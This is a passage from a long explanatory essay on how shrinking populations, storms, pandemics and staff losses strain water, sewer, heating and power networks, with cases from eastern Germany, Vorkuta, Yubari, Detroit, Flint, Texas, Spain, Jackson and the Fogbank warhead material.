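Pipes and roads are harder to scale back than shops or clinics. When a town's last bank closes, residents can use one in the next town, but they need running water at home, so the water company has to keep a pipe in every street where someone still lives.

### Pipes built for more people

A water main 10 kilometres long and 40 centimetres wide holds about 1,260 cubic metres, roughly what 10,000 people use in a day at 125 litres each. If half of them leave, the water takes two days to get through instead of one, and bacteria have more time to grow. The water company can flush the main by opening hydrants, but to get back to one day it would have to throw away as much water as its customers use. A main 28 centimetres wide would also work, but laying it means digging up 10 kilometres of road, and firefighters may need more water than it can deliver.

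Sewage has to flow fast enough to carry solids along. With less water, the solids settle and crews have to flush them out. Sewage that sits too long gives off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs, and bacteria on the damp pipe walls turn the gas into sulphuric acid, which corrodes concrete. For *Demographic change as a challenge* (2010), Hillenbrand, Niederste-Hollenberg and colleagues interviewed sewage managers in 19 German communities, 12 of them in the east. Smells and corrosion occurred mainly where several conditions combined, such as long pressurised sewers, gentle slopes and low water use, and it was hard to say how much depopulation contributed. The researchers thought rising costs mattered more.

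Florentin, in *Shrinking Networks, Growing Solidarities?*, puts the fixed costs of such networks at 50 to 85 per cent of the total. The effect on residents depends on why water use fell. The table shows what happens when it halves, assuming that residents pay for everything:

| Cause of the fall in water use | Fixed share of costs | Cost per cubic metre | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the residents leave | 50% | +50% | +50% |
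| Half the residents leave | 85% | +85% | +85% |
| A quarter leave and the rest use a third less | 50% | +50% | unchanged |
| A quarter leave and the rest use a third less | 85% | +85% | +23% |

A steep rise in the price of water can therefore exaggerate the burden on each household. The table is too optimistic for a town where factories paid much of the bill, because residents take on that share when the factories close.

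*Decreasing Population and Rising Costs of Providing Water and Sewage Treatment* compares districts within one German municipality and finds that sewer costs per head fall steadily as density rises. The evidence for water is weaker, with some sign that water costs per head rise again in the densest areas. If everyone pays the same charge, people in denser districts subsidise those in emptier ones.

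Roads cost nearly as much to maintain when fewer people use them, because lorries and frost do most of the damage. But a council can let a road decline in stages, first resurfacing it less often, then only patching it, and finally returning it to gravel, as road agencies in more than 20 American states have done with some rural roads. A council has fewer such options with a water network, because dirty groundwater can enter through leaks once the pressure drops too far.

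### Eastern Germany after 1990

Much of East Germany's industry closed after reunification in 1990, and many people moved west or to new houses in the suburbs. *Shrinking cities* (Schroeter, 2008) reports that Halle lost about 84,000 people, leaving 232,000. Silberhöhe, one of the city's prefabricated housing estates, shrank from 40,000 people to 14,000. Magdeburg lost over a quarter of its population and most of its 80,000 industrial jobs.

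Water use in the shrinking cities of eastern Germany fell much further than population, so depopulation was only part of the reason for their underused pipes. Florentin gives a drop of 50 to 70 per cent in most of these cities, and of 50 to 80 per cent for Magdeburg's water and energy networks. Magdeburg lost a quarter of its residents, which alone would have cut its water use by about a quarter. Most of the rest of the drop presumably came from closed factories and households using less water. Water use also fell by over 20 per cent in Paris and over 40 per cent in Seville, although neither city lost many people.

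Many towns had also enlarged their networks in the 1990s because they expected to grow. The sewage works in Weißwasser had pumps designed for 46,000 people, but by 2008 the town had only 20,000. The works used one of its two treatment lines, and the pumps ran so far below capacity that they wore out and the utility had to replace them.

In Halle, annual heat sales fell by about 1,000 gigawatt-hours between 1993 and 2006, to 702 gigawatt-hours. The utility attributed a quarter of the fall to industry and the rest to depopulation, better insulation and more careful use. It connected two separate heating systems to the main one, replaced six local networks in Silberhöhe with one, and fitted variable-speed pumps. Its technical manager estimated that urban restructuring had cost the company 4.5 million euros in total, or about 19 euros per resident.

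Magdeburg's utility looked for more customers by merging with other networks and taking over management of neighbouring ones. The regional water company, which supplies 770,000 people in 338 communities, introduced a "solidarity tariff" under which the city pays slightly more than its own costs and surrounding communities pay less than theirs. Magdeburg has about 230,000 residents, so each pays roughly 2.30 euros extra to save each person elsewhere in the supply area one euro. The city also benefits from the larger network, because extending it to Wittenberg, which also had underused pipes, reduced the risk of stagnant water in Magdeburg.

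### What demolition achieved

Around 2000, more than a million flats stood empty in eastern Germany. The federal government's *Bund-Länder-Bericht zum Programm Stadtumbau Ost* (2012) notes that builders had put up more than 693,000 new flats there in the 1990s, helped by tax breaks, and that conversions of existing buildings had added 83,000. Many of the old flats were in poor condition, but far fewer flats would have stood empty without the added ones.

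The government responded in 2002 with Stadtumbau Ost, an urban restructuring programme. By the end of 2011, federal, state and local authorities had provided about 2.7 billion euros to 442 towns, and owners had demolished about 300,000 flats. That is about 9,000 euros per flat, but demolition cost the programme less than this because the money also paid for renovating town centres. Liebmann reported in 2010, summarising an official evaluation, that the number of empty flats had fallen steadily, mainly because of the demolitions, and that housing markets had stabilised. In a later evaluation, *Gemeinsame Evaluierung der Programme Stadtumbau Ost und Stadtumbau West* (2017), Buhtz, Gerth and colleagues also credit the programme with substantial progress but say that much remained to be done.

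Demolishing empty blocks saves a water company money only if it can then close some pipes, which depends on which blocks come down first. Suppose an estate has ten streets and half the blocks on each are empty. If the owners demolish only the empty blocks, all ten streets still need pipes. If the remaining residents first move into the blocks on five of the streets, the company can close the pipes on the other five.

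Weißwasser came close to this by demolishing from the edge of town inwards, while its utility rebuilt the networks in the same order. In eastern Zeitz, renovated, full blocks stood next to empty ones with a different owner. The empty blocks came down one at a time, and the utility had to reroute heat, gas, water and electricity around the gaps, which could add to its costs. At first, planners mostly ignored the pipes when they chose which houses to demolish, and the programme had no separate funding for infrastructure until 2006.

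Matthias Koziol, an engineering professor in Cottbus whom Schroeter interviewed, thought it was easier to agree on demolition in eastern Germany because a few housing associations owned many of the homes. In Halle, the mayor, the associations and the utilities set the dates and order of demolition in binding contracts. Such contracts would be much harder to arrange in a city of owner-occupied houses.

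Halle, Magdeburg, Weißwasser and Zeitz all kept their networks running. The decline was not always permanent. Leipzig's population fell from about 530,000 in 1989 to under 440,000 in 1998, but has since passed 600,000, partly because the city absorbed some of its suburbs. The city now has a housing shortage, and the spare capacity in its networks is presumably useful again.

### Vorkuta and Yubari

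Vorkuta, a coal-mining city in the Russian Arctic, had about 115,000 people in 1989 and 57,000 in 2021. Most of its mines closed after the Soviet Union broke up, and many of the mining settlements around it emptied. Under a policy they call managed shrinkage, the authorities offer the last households in a half-empty block a flat nearer the centre, then disconnect the block from heat, water and power.

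The savings are large because one occupied flat can keep a whole block on the heating network. If five blocks of 60 flats have 12 households each, the utility has to heat five buildings for 60 households, who would fit in one. Moving them all into one block lets it close the other four and the pipes that lead to them. But people continue to leave Vorkuta, so the authorities have to repeat the moves, and some residents refuse to go. There is much less published evidence on the costs in Vorkuta than on those in eastern Germany.

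OECD's *Adapting spatial planning, housing and infrastructure to demographic change* describes Japan's national strategy of "compact and networked" settlements, under which the government accepts that some areas will empty and tries to concentrate services in well-connected centres. Since 2014, municipalities have been able to designate zones where they want homes and services. People may still build outside the zones after notifying the authorities, so the plans can change a city only slowly.

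The former coal town of Yubari, on Japan's northern island of Hokkaido, had to shrink much faster. It had over 100,000 people in 1960 and has fewer than 7,000 now. The town had borrowed heavily to build tourist attractions, and in 2007 it entered the national government's equivalent of bankruptcy for towns. It dismissed staff, raised taxes and fees, merged its schools into one primary and one junior high school, and replaced its 171-bed hospital with a 19-bed clinic. It also moved public housing tenants closer together.

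Yubari still has running water, but its price is among the highest in Japan, at roughly double the national average. This is a modest increase for a town that has lost more than nine tenths of its people. National grants and the closure of unused pipes probably explain much of why the price isn't higher. Without any help, a town of 7,000 that had to maintain all of a network built for 100,000 would presumably pay many times more.

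### Detroit and Flint

Detroit, which has lost about two thirds of its people since 1950, fared much worse. By 2013, around 40 per cent of its 88,000 streetlights didn't work, tens of thousands of buildings stood abandoned, and the city filed for bankruptcy with debts of about 18 billion dollars. It had roughly two retired employees for every one still working, and their pensions and health care were a fixed cost from when Detroit was larger.

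Population loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the Detroit metropolitan area had nearly as many people in 2010 as in 1970. Many residents and employers had moved from the city to its suburbs, taking much of the tax base with them, while poorer people stayed. If the city had shared taxes with its suburbs, as Magdeburg shares water costs with its neighbours, it might have kept its lights on.

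Detroit's water department served about 4 million people, most of them in the suburbs, so its main works had plenty of users. In 2014 the department cut off around 30,000 households that hadn't paid. They lost their water because they were poor or in debt, although the system was still running and had enough capacity to supply them.

Detroit considered planned contraction in 2010, when the mayor suggested moving people out of the emptiest districts, but residents objected strongly. The city mostly had detached houses with thousands of separate owners, so it had no equivalent of Halle's committee. It did get its streetlights back. A new authority had installed about 65,000 by the end of 2016, far fewer than the old number but enough to light the city again.

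Flint, a car-making city north-west of Detroit, had nearly 200,000 people in 1960 and about half that in 2014. It bought treated water from Detroit until April 2014, when a manager whom the state had appointed to cut costs switched the supply to the Flint River. The switch was expected to save about 5 million dollars over two years. The city didn't add the usual anti-corrosion chemical, which would have cost about 100 dollars a day. Lead from old pipes got into the tap water, and at least 12 people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. The city went back to Detroit's water in October 2015.

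Flint's oversized pipes probably made matters worse, because the water spent longer in contact with the lead and lost more of its chlorine. Depopulation also contributed to the financial trouble that led the state to send a manager. But Detroit had lost an even larger share of its people, and the water it supplied to Flint was safe. The immediate cause was the decision to leave out the corrosion-control chemical, a mistake a growing city could also have made. By 2025, contractors had replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes in Flint, mostly with state and federal money.

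### A sewer collapse in a growing city

On 28 January 2025, a road in Yashio, near Tokyo, collapsed into a broken sewer, and a lorry fell into the hole, killing the driver. The authorities asked about 1.2 million people in 12 municipalities to use less water for the next two weeks. The concrete sewer, 4.75 metres wide, had been in use since 1983 and hadn't reached its standard life of 50 years. Investigators thought acid from hydrogen sulphide had most likely corroded it.

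Yashio's population had grown by about a quarter since 2000, so old pipes can fail without depopulation. The same chemical process affects underused sewers, but this sewer was heavily used. Later that year, inspections of high-risk large sewers across Japan found about 70 kilometres that needed repair within a year.

Population probably matters more for the repair. Saitama, the prefecture that runs the sewer, has over 7 million people and could pay for an emergency bypass and years of rebuilding. A remote town with a few thousand people couldn't have done so by itself. Yashio also shows a drawback of mergers. A shared sewer spreads fixed costs over 12 municipalities, but a break affects all 12.

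### Municipal budgets

The OECD's *Adapting multi-level governance, finance, service and infrastructure provision to demographic change* describes a "scissors effect", in which a shrinking region's revenues fall while its costs per resident rise. Councils often cut maintenance first, which can lead to the repair backlogs discussed earlier. Central government support doesn't necessarily make up the difference. In Spain, grants per head tended to rise more in provinces with growing populations.

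Poland provides some of the most recent figures. According to wGospodarce's *Brak mieszkańców działa jak progresywny podatek*, a news article on a 2026 report by the Polish Economic Institute, 70 per cent of Polish municipalities lost population between 2004 and 2024. Their costs per user rose faster than those of growing municipalities. The table shows how much more the municipalities with the deepest population losses spent than the growing ones, in zloty a year:

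| Spending | Extra cost in 2015 | Extra cost in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, per resident | 102 | 395 |
| Education, per pupil | 727 | 2,100 |
| Social assistance | 12 | 194 |

Prices rose by about half over this period, so the gap in administration costs grew about two and a half times in real terms. Administration is probably the best measure of the effect of size, since every municipality, however small, needs a mayor and an office, whereas spending on social assistance also depends on how old and poor the residents are. Even the administration gap is only about 90 euros per resident a year, which is a burden but far from a breakdown.

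The same report found that a 1 per cent fall in population went with a fall of about 0.3 per cent in a municipality's own revenue. A municipality that loses 10 per cent of its people would lose about 3 per cent of this revenue, leaving about 8 per cent more for each remaining resident. It could balance its budget by cutting total costs by 3 per cent. Budgets come under pressure when costs fall by less than that, or rise for other reasons.

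Other causes can easily outweigh population loss. Money.pl's *Polskie miasta wyludniają się. To finansowa pułapka* (2026) reports that Bełchatów lost 15 per cent of its people in 11 years while running costs per resident rose by 172 per cent. With the same total spending and no loss of people, costs per resident would still have risen by about 131 per cent. Inflation, higher wages and new duties for local government probably explain most of that rise.

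In 2024, 24 per cent of Polish municipalities spent more on administration, education and social assistance than they received in own revenue. The state pays for much of their spending through grants and shared taxes, so they aren't necessarily close to failure, but they depend on those transfers continuing.

Some future costs are still avoidable. According to Interia Biznes' *Gminy budują z myślą o przyszłości. Ta może przynieść kosztowną niespodziankę*, Polish municipal plans allow for 60 million people, although the official forecast for 2060 is 28.4 million. The OECD found that residential built-up areas grew between 2010 and 2020 in 89 regions that were losing people. Some Swedish municipalities are still repaying loans for buildings they demolished long ago.

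FRDL, a Polish foundation that works with local governments, found that closeness to a big city explains at most a third of the differences between municipalities. It attributed the rest to what each municipality does, so local policy may matter a good deal. But the rest also includes factors that councils don't control, such as the huge coal mine near Bełchatów.

### Small American water systems

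*Thousands of U.S. Cities Could Become Virtual Ghost Towns by 2100* (Nuwer, 2024) reports on a study which found that 43 per cent of more than 24,000 American cities were losing residents, and projected that about half of all cities would lose 12 to 23 per cent of their people by 2100. These losses are much milder than the title suggests. Even 23 per cent over 80 years is about 0.3 per cent a year, and the OECD classes anything below 0.5 per cent a year as mild decline, with only marginal effects on budgets.

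The smallest water systems are already in trouble at their present size. In June 2026, the water news organisation Circle of Blue reported that the credit rating agency S&P had lowered its outlook for small water and sewage utilities from stable to negative in 2025, for the first time. Small systems accounted for 91 per cent of its downgrades. In an industry survey of utilities, only 43 per cent charged enough to cover their costs. Small systems often have volunteer board members who don't know how to apply for grants. In 15 states, only about a third of the projects for which small systems sought federal loan money advanced to the next stage. Many of their pipes date from around 1970.

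Most of these problems come from being small, whether or not the place used to be larger. A firm in Arizona runs 11 systems with between 29 and about 1,100 connections each, and some of the systems have never been larger. They remain in service because one firm running several systems can employ operators that none could afford alone.

Circle of Blue cites research by Manny Teodoro that suggests merging water systems until they have about 20,000 connections, or 60,000 people. At that size, the most serious water-quality violations become much rarer and running costs more reasonable. This is a target for mergers rather than a minimum size, since thousands of smaller systems deliver water every day. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Find Innovative Ways to Support Rural and Small Water Systems* (2026) describes how several states now encourage mergers. North Carolina also has a fund for struggling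 utilities.

### How often service was lost

There seems to be no register of what happened to the networks of shrinking towns, so nobody can give a reliable failure rate. Of the eight declining places described above, two, Detroit and Flint, lost a network service that nobody had planned to close. Vorkuta closed parts of its networks on purpose, and the other five kept theirs. Writers tend to choose places that did unusually well or badly. Adding Jackson, Mississippi, where the water supply failed in 2022, would make the count three of nine, but most shrinking towns never have a notable failure.

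Subsidies seem to have made the most difference. Yubari would probably have lost more without national support, and Flint's new pipes were funded mostly by the state and federal governments. In eastern Germany, money for demolition helped housing associations first and utilities only later. Subsidies can also make a critical size hard to detect. Some of the villages around Magdeburg might be unable to pay for their own pipes, but this won't be clear while the city shares the cost.

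Mergers worked well around Magdeburg, where the utilities had neighbours with spare capacity and agreed on how to share the costs. They are harder where local people expect to lose services or influence. Greece, Estonia and Latvia each cut their number of municipalities by more than 60 per cent in a decade, and the OECD notes that the efficiency gains from such reforms vary. Merging two offices also does not reduce the cost of the pipes between them.

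Abandoning a district ends its service permanently but can protect service in the rest of the town. Households that have to leave may lose homes they own. In Vorkuta, the authorities had flats to offer because so many other people had already left. A town that waits until its budget has run out may have no money to move anyone.

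## Sudden losses of power, workers and skills

The shrinking towns of Germany and Japan had years to close pipes and merge utilities, but a storm or an epidemic can take away much of a system's power or staff within hours or weeks, before anyone can scale the system back. Power grids are the clearest example because engineers know many of their thresholds exactly.

### Texas, February 2021

American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles a second, and the generators in their power stations turn in step with this frequency. When customers use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Low frequency can damage turbines, so automatic switches disconnect a station if the frequency stays low for too long. The remaining stations then have more demand to meet, and the frequency drops further.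 Operators can stop this by cutting off some customers.

Texas came within minutes of losing its whole grid this way, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards. Arctic air froze power stations and gas wells just as people turned up their electric heating. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW) on the evening of 14 February, and a few hours later stations began to fail faster than the grid operator, ERCOT, could replace their output. If the grid's frequency stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, many stations would disconnect. At 59.3 Hz, equipment would automatically cut off 5 per cent of demand.

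| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Total cuts ERCOT had ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 1:57 a.m. | 59.69 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | 60.00 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, stations producing about 17,000 MW would have disconnected. That was more than a quarter of the supply still running, and the rest might have followed. Low or rapidly changing frequency did shut down thirteen generating units totalling 3,959 MW, so the feedback had already begun. Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, said a full blackout could have lasted for months.

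The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening, and ERCOT ordered the last customers reconnected late on 17 February. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly because of the outages. The cuts also worsened the gas shortage, which frozen wells had started. Most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed weren't on the list of customers to spare from the cuts, so some lost the electricity they needed to supply gas to power stations. FERC and NERC couldn't tell how much gas was lost this way.

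The same cold hit the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in Oklahoma, Kansas and other central states. SPP lost nearly as large a share of its generation, but its customers suffered much less.

| | Texas | SPP |
|---|---|---|
| Record winter demand | 69,871 MW | 43,661 MW |
| Average generation out of action at the worst time | 34,000 MW (49% of record demand) | 20,000 MW (46%) |
| Most it could import, or did import | 1,220 MW (2%) | 6,457 MW (15%) |
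| Largest cut to customers | 20,000 MW (29%) | 2,718 MW (6%) |
| Duration of the cuts | nearly three days | about four hours |

SPP imported power from states further east, where the weather was milder. On both days when SPP cut off customers, overloaded lines had just interrupted those imports, and it reconnected them once the imports resumed. Spare power stations must have helped as well, since the imports were much smaller than the lost generation. Texas has only weak links to other grids. It could have imported more with stronger links, but FERC and NERC think its neighbours would then probably have had less.

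Losing a given power station lowers the frequency faster in a small grid than in a large one, because a small grid has fewer spinning machines to slow the fall. Texas keeps at least 2,300 MW in reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of its two largest units. That is about 3 per cent of its record winter demand. An isolated grid a tenth of the size would need about ten times that share to cover the same two units. In practice it would build smaller power stations, which usually cost more for each unit of power. Electricity gets steadily more expensive as grids get smaller, but there is no size at which a grid stops working, and islands with a few hundred people run on diesel generators.

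### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports lost demand of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by high voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when long lines carry little power. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. A station disconnects if the voltage gets high enough to damage it. The grid then has less capacity to absorb reactive power, and the lines carry less power, so the voltage rises again and may push the next station over its limit. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which stations disconnected.

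*28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), the European grid operators' summary of the official investigation, reports that stations producing 355 MW in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW was lost in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. These losses totalled only about 8 per cent of Spanish demand. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected, and the peninsula's grid was isolated and collapsing.

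In Spain, automatic equipment cut off customers, as ERCOT's operators had done by hand, but this couldn't help because voltage rises when lines carry less power. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on manually. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Extra staff would have made little difference to a cascade that took 24 seconds, though automatic switches might have. ENTSO-E found no single root cause.

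Both grids had sharp thresholds, in frequency or voltage, that did not depend on population. Both losses were also reversible. According to Power Peak Digest, another trade publication, Portugal's grid was fully back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00. Engineers first had to start a few power stations that need no outside electricity, build small separate grids around them, and join those grids together. Some of the first attempts failed, but by 15:30 eight of the small grids were running in Spain. According to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators, hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco helped restore power. It also helped that the equipment was largely undamaged and the staff were at work.

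### Absent workers in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened to leave infrastructure short of staff. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations*, a study by Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used a monthly survey of about 54,000 households to count full-time workers who had worked less than 35 hours in one week of the month because of illness, injury or quarantine. In April 2020 they made up 2.2 per cent of all full-time workers, about the same as in earlier years, but the rate was much higher in some occupations.

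| Occupation | Usual absence in April | Absence in April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including childcare | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare support, such as nursing aides | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Production, including meat processing and plant operators | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Transport and moving goods | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Doctors, nurses and medical technicians | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The evidence for the last two increases is weaker. All of these figures are far below the 40 per cent loss of workers that one of Rodriguez's experts thought might bring down an economy. The survey leaves out people who stayed at home from fear or to look after children, and fewer households than usual answered it that spring.

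Absences concentrated in particular workplaces can also cut output by more than the national average suggests. Outbreaks closed whole meat plants in the United States, and processing fell by 40 per cent at its worst, although only 3.7 per cent of production workers nationally were absent. Output was close to normal again by early summer.

Small control rooms have a similar weakness. Suppose a water plant has five operators who fall ill independently, each with a 2.2 per cent chance of being away in a given week. Two or more will be away in about one week in 200. If the chance is 5 per cent, it's about one week in 44. But operators share a room and catch the same infections, so they are more likely to be away together. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, cite a warning from the American electricity industry that one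 infection could send a whole shift into quarantine, and that companies without a plan could run out of control-room staff in a few weeks.

Some utilities responded by having staff live at work. New York's grid operator housed about 40 people at its control centres for several weeks in the spring of 2020 to run a grid that serves more than 19 million. Crews at some water works and at factories making materials for protective equipment stayed on site for about a month, sometimes while a replacement crew quarantined at home. A control room therefore needs very few people compared with the number it serves, but the New York staff still relied on thousands of others to repair lines and run the power stations.

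Water utilities had more trouble with staffing than the national absence figures suggest. In an industry survey from October 2021, a third of them reported staff shortages that affected their operations, and 40 per cent had difficulty hiring. They still kept the water running almost everywhere.

### A deadlier pandemic

In a study for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that plans for global catastrophes, Mulhall and colleagues consider a virus as contagious as measles and at least as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Disposable masks would not protect indoor workers well enough, so these workers would need reusable respirators that seal tightly or blow filtered air. The researchers estimated how many of these respirators the United States could find in the first three months and how many it would need. Because many inputs are uncertain, they used a Monte Carlo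 simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculates the result.

| | Best estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Vital workers | 27 million | 14–48 million |
| Respirators they would need | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| National, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| Stockpiles plus respirators held by makers, shops and workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
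| Respirators needed to keep making and delivering more | 0.27 million | 0.11–0.66 million |

The highest estimate of the respirator supply, 12 million, is below the lowest estimate of the need, 16 million. But national stockpiles of about 440,000 could probably protect the people who make and deliver new respirators, so the shortage would ease if production grew quickly enough.

The lowest estimate of vital workers, 14 million, is about 4 per cent of the American population. This is a rough critical number of workers for a modern country, but only for three months. Working with so few people would mean closing restaurants, postponing most health care and managing with half of the essential energy workers. The researchers themselves chose several of the shares of workers to count as vital, such as a fifth of transport workers and a tenth of most factory workers.

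Their figures also suggest that water and power would be easier to protect than food. The 14 million include 110,000 water workers and 660,000 energy workers. If hospitals and the armed forces gave up their respirators, the stockpiles would provide nearly two for each of these 770,000 workers. The shortage is so large because food and health care account for another 9 million.

Mulhall and colleagues describe how failures could spread. People without water or electricity can't easily wash their hands or stay at home, so infections rise, more workers fall ill and more utilities fail. They support the first step with an estimate that a ban on disconnecting households could have reduced American COVID-19 infections by 9 per cent and deaths by 15 per cent. They don't estimate the strength of the other steps, so it is unclear whether the losses would die out or grow. Fear could matter as much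 as illness. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 per cent, largely because people were afraid of infection, although few caught the virus.

The simulation covers only protective equipment. It doesn't model how many workers would stay away or how many a water plant could lose before it stopped, so the evidence for a possible collapse comes from published reports and eight interviews. The researchers call their work an initial analysis and say that health care and transport need more attention. In the latest version, which ALLFED dates to April 2026, Mulhall and colleagues still find far too little protective equipment, and they say more directly that labour shortages could cause vital sectors to collapse.

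### Venezuela and Jackson

Workers who leave because of low pay may not come back, unlike workers who are ill. On 7 March 2019, most of Venezuela lost power, and it took about a week to restore most of the supply. More large blackouts followed that month. Independent engineers mostly blamed a brush fire under the high-voltage lines from the Guri dam, which supplied most of the country's electricity, while the government blamed American sabotage. Guri's turbines shut down, and the operators failed several times to restart the grid.

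Thousands of skilled workers had left Corpoelec, the state electricity company, as hyperinflation cut monthly wages to the equivalent of a few dollars. Their departure could help explain both the fire and the slow restart, because the company needed crews to clear brush and staff experienced in restarting a national grid. Former employees said few such staff remained.

But Venezuela had serious power shortages in 2009 and 2010, years before most of the emigration, when a drought emptied much of Guri's reservoir. The government then spent billions of dollars on oil- and gas-fired stations. By 2019 many stood idle for lack of fuel, spare parts or repairs, so little could replace Guri when its lines failed. Even a full staff couldn't have run the stations without parts. Venezuela also still had more than 25 million people, several times as many as Denmark or Uruguay, which have reliable grids.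 Mismanagement and lack of money seem to have come first and then driven away the staff who might have limited the damage.

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, shrank from about 200,000 people in 1980 to about 150,000 in 2022. Its main water treatment plant already had broken pumps when the Pearl River flooded in late August 2022, and most of the city lost water pressure. Mississippi requires an operator with the highest licence to be on duty at such plants at all hours. By the earlier calculation of five operators for each post, Jackson's two main plants needed at least ten. The city had too few, and they worked long overtime.

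Jackson had trouble recruiting water operators at the wages it offered, partly because faulty meters and bills had left it short of revenue. It needed only about ten, which a city of 150,000 can surely produce. As in the small-town example, the critical number was the number of licensed staff, and Jackson fell below it despite having far more residents than thousands of places with safe water.

Within days, the state took over the emergency, a rented pump arrived, and other states sent operators. Pressure was back in about a week, and residents could drink the water without boiling it by mid-September. Because the pump and the operators arrived together, it is unclear which mattered more. The longer-term repair is better evidence. Congress provided 600 million dollars that December, and a court-appointed manager hired a contractor to staff the plants within a few months, but replacing the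 worn-out pipes takes years. Money can replace missing operators quickly as long as there are trained operators elsewhere.

### The Fogbank problem

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads, which required more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all of the staff who knew it had retired or left.

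Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material had defects. They eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification removed the impurity. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known it mattered. Solving the production problems cost 69 million dollars, and the first refurbished warheads were about a year late.

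Stross's readers worried about losing tacit knowledge, but Fogbank shows that a process can also depend on something none of its experts know about. Better manuals or interviews with retired workers might have saved time, but they probably wouldn't have revealed the impurity. Continuous production would have kept the impurity in the process by accident, at least until the supplier changed.

A shortage of people did not cause the loss of Fogbank, since the American population grew by more than 50 million between 1989 and 2008. For years nobody was learning to make the material, and in Henrich's model a skill with no learners is lost at any population size. Recovery was possible because the country still had chemists, instruments and money. The 69 million dollars came to about 23 cents per American, but it would be 69 dollars per person in a country of one million. A society that lost hundreds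 of processes at once would also need the same few chemists for all of them.

Britain had a similar problem with submarines. It designed no new class for years after the Cold War, and the workforce at its shipyard in Barrow fell from about 13,000 to about 3,000. The first Astute submarine was nearly five years late. Britain solved the problem partly by bringing in experienced staff from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, who still had the skills Britain had lost.

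### How much of the help came from outside

| Loss | Time to recover | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Texas grid, 2021 | about three days | very little power |
| Spanish and Portuguese grids, 2025 | 12 to 16 hours | power from France and Morocco |
| American meat processing, 2020 | about two months | not much |
| Venezuelan grid, 2019 | about a week, then more blackouts | little |
| Jackson's water, 2022 | about a week for pressure, years for pipes | operators, a pump and federal money |
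| Fogbank | about a year longer than planned | none from abroad |
| British submarines | several years | American designers and engineers |

The fastest recoveries were in places that still had working equipment and trained staff. Outside power sped up the restart in Spain, but engineers there had also started eight small grids from Spanish power stations within three hours. Texas reconnected its customers almost entirely with its own power. Jackson and Britain had lost workers or parts and got replacements from places that still had them.

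If the loss were worldwide, nowhere would be left to send help. Mulhall and colleagues expect that in an extreme pandemic even a local collapse would bring little outside help, because neighbouring regions and countries would be busy protecting their own people. Without it, Jackson would have had to train its own operators, which takes years for the highest licence. Large transformers would be even harder to replace. They can take two years or more to arrive in normal times, and the few factories that make them need electricity, steel and copper from elsewhere.

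A worldwide blackout that left machines and staff unharmed might end quickly, because each region could restart from its own hydroelectric plants, as Spain did. But the batteries that run switches and communications at substations often last between eight hours and a day, so 16 hours without power is close to the limit at some sites. Once the batteries run out, crews have to bring a generator and fuel to each substation before they can switch it back on. A region may therefore have enough workers to restart its grid on the first day but too few by the third.

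## Whether a threshold can be located in advance

Grid operators in Texas knew before the 2021 storm that power stations would start to disconnect if the frequency stayed at 59.4 hertz. Nobody has a comparable figure for the population of a town or an industry, so researchers have looked for indirect ways to tell that a threshold is near. Some search past data for patterns that should appear before any tipping point. Others project a population forward and choose a level they consider dangerous.

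### Slower recovery near a tipping point

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposes that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show similar warning signs before they tip. The main one is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks.

The hunted population in the earlier Allee example shows why. It settles where growth balances hunting. If a hard winter kills a few extra animals, the survivors normally add animals faster than hunters kill them, so the population recovers. As hunting increases, the population settles closer to the size at which growth per head is highest. Near that peak, losing a few animals barely changes growth per head, so recovery is slow.

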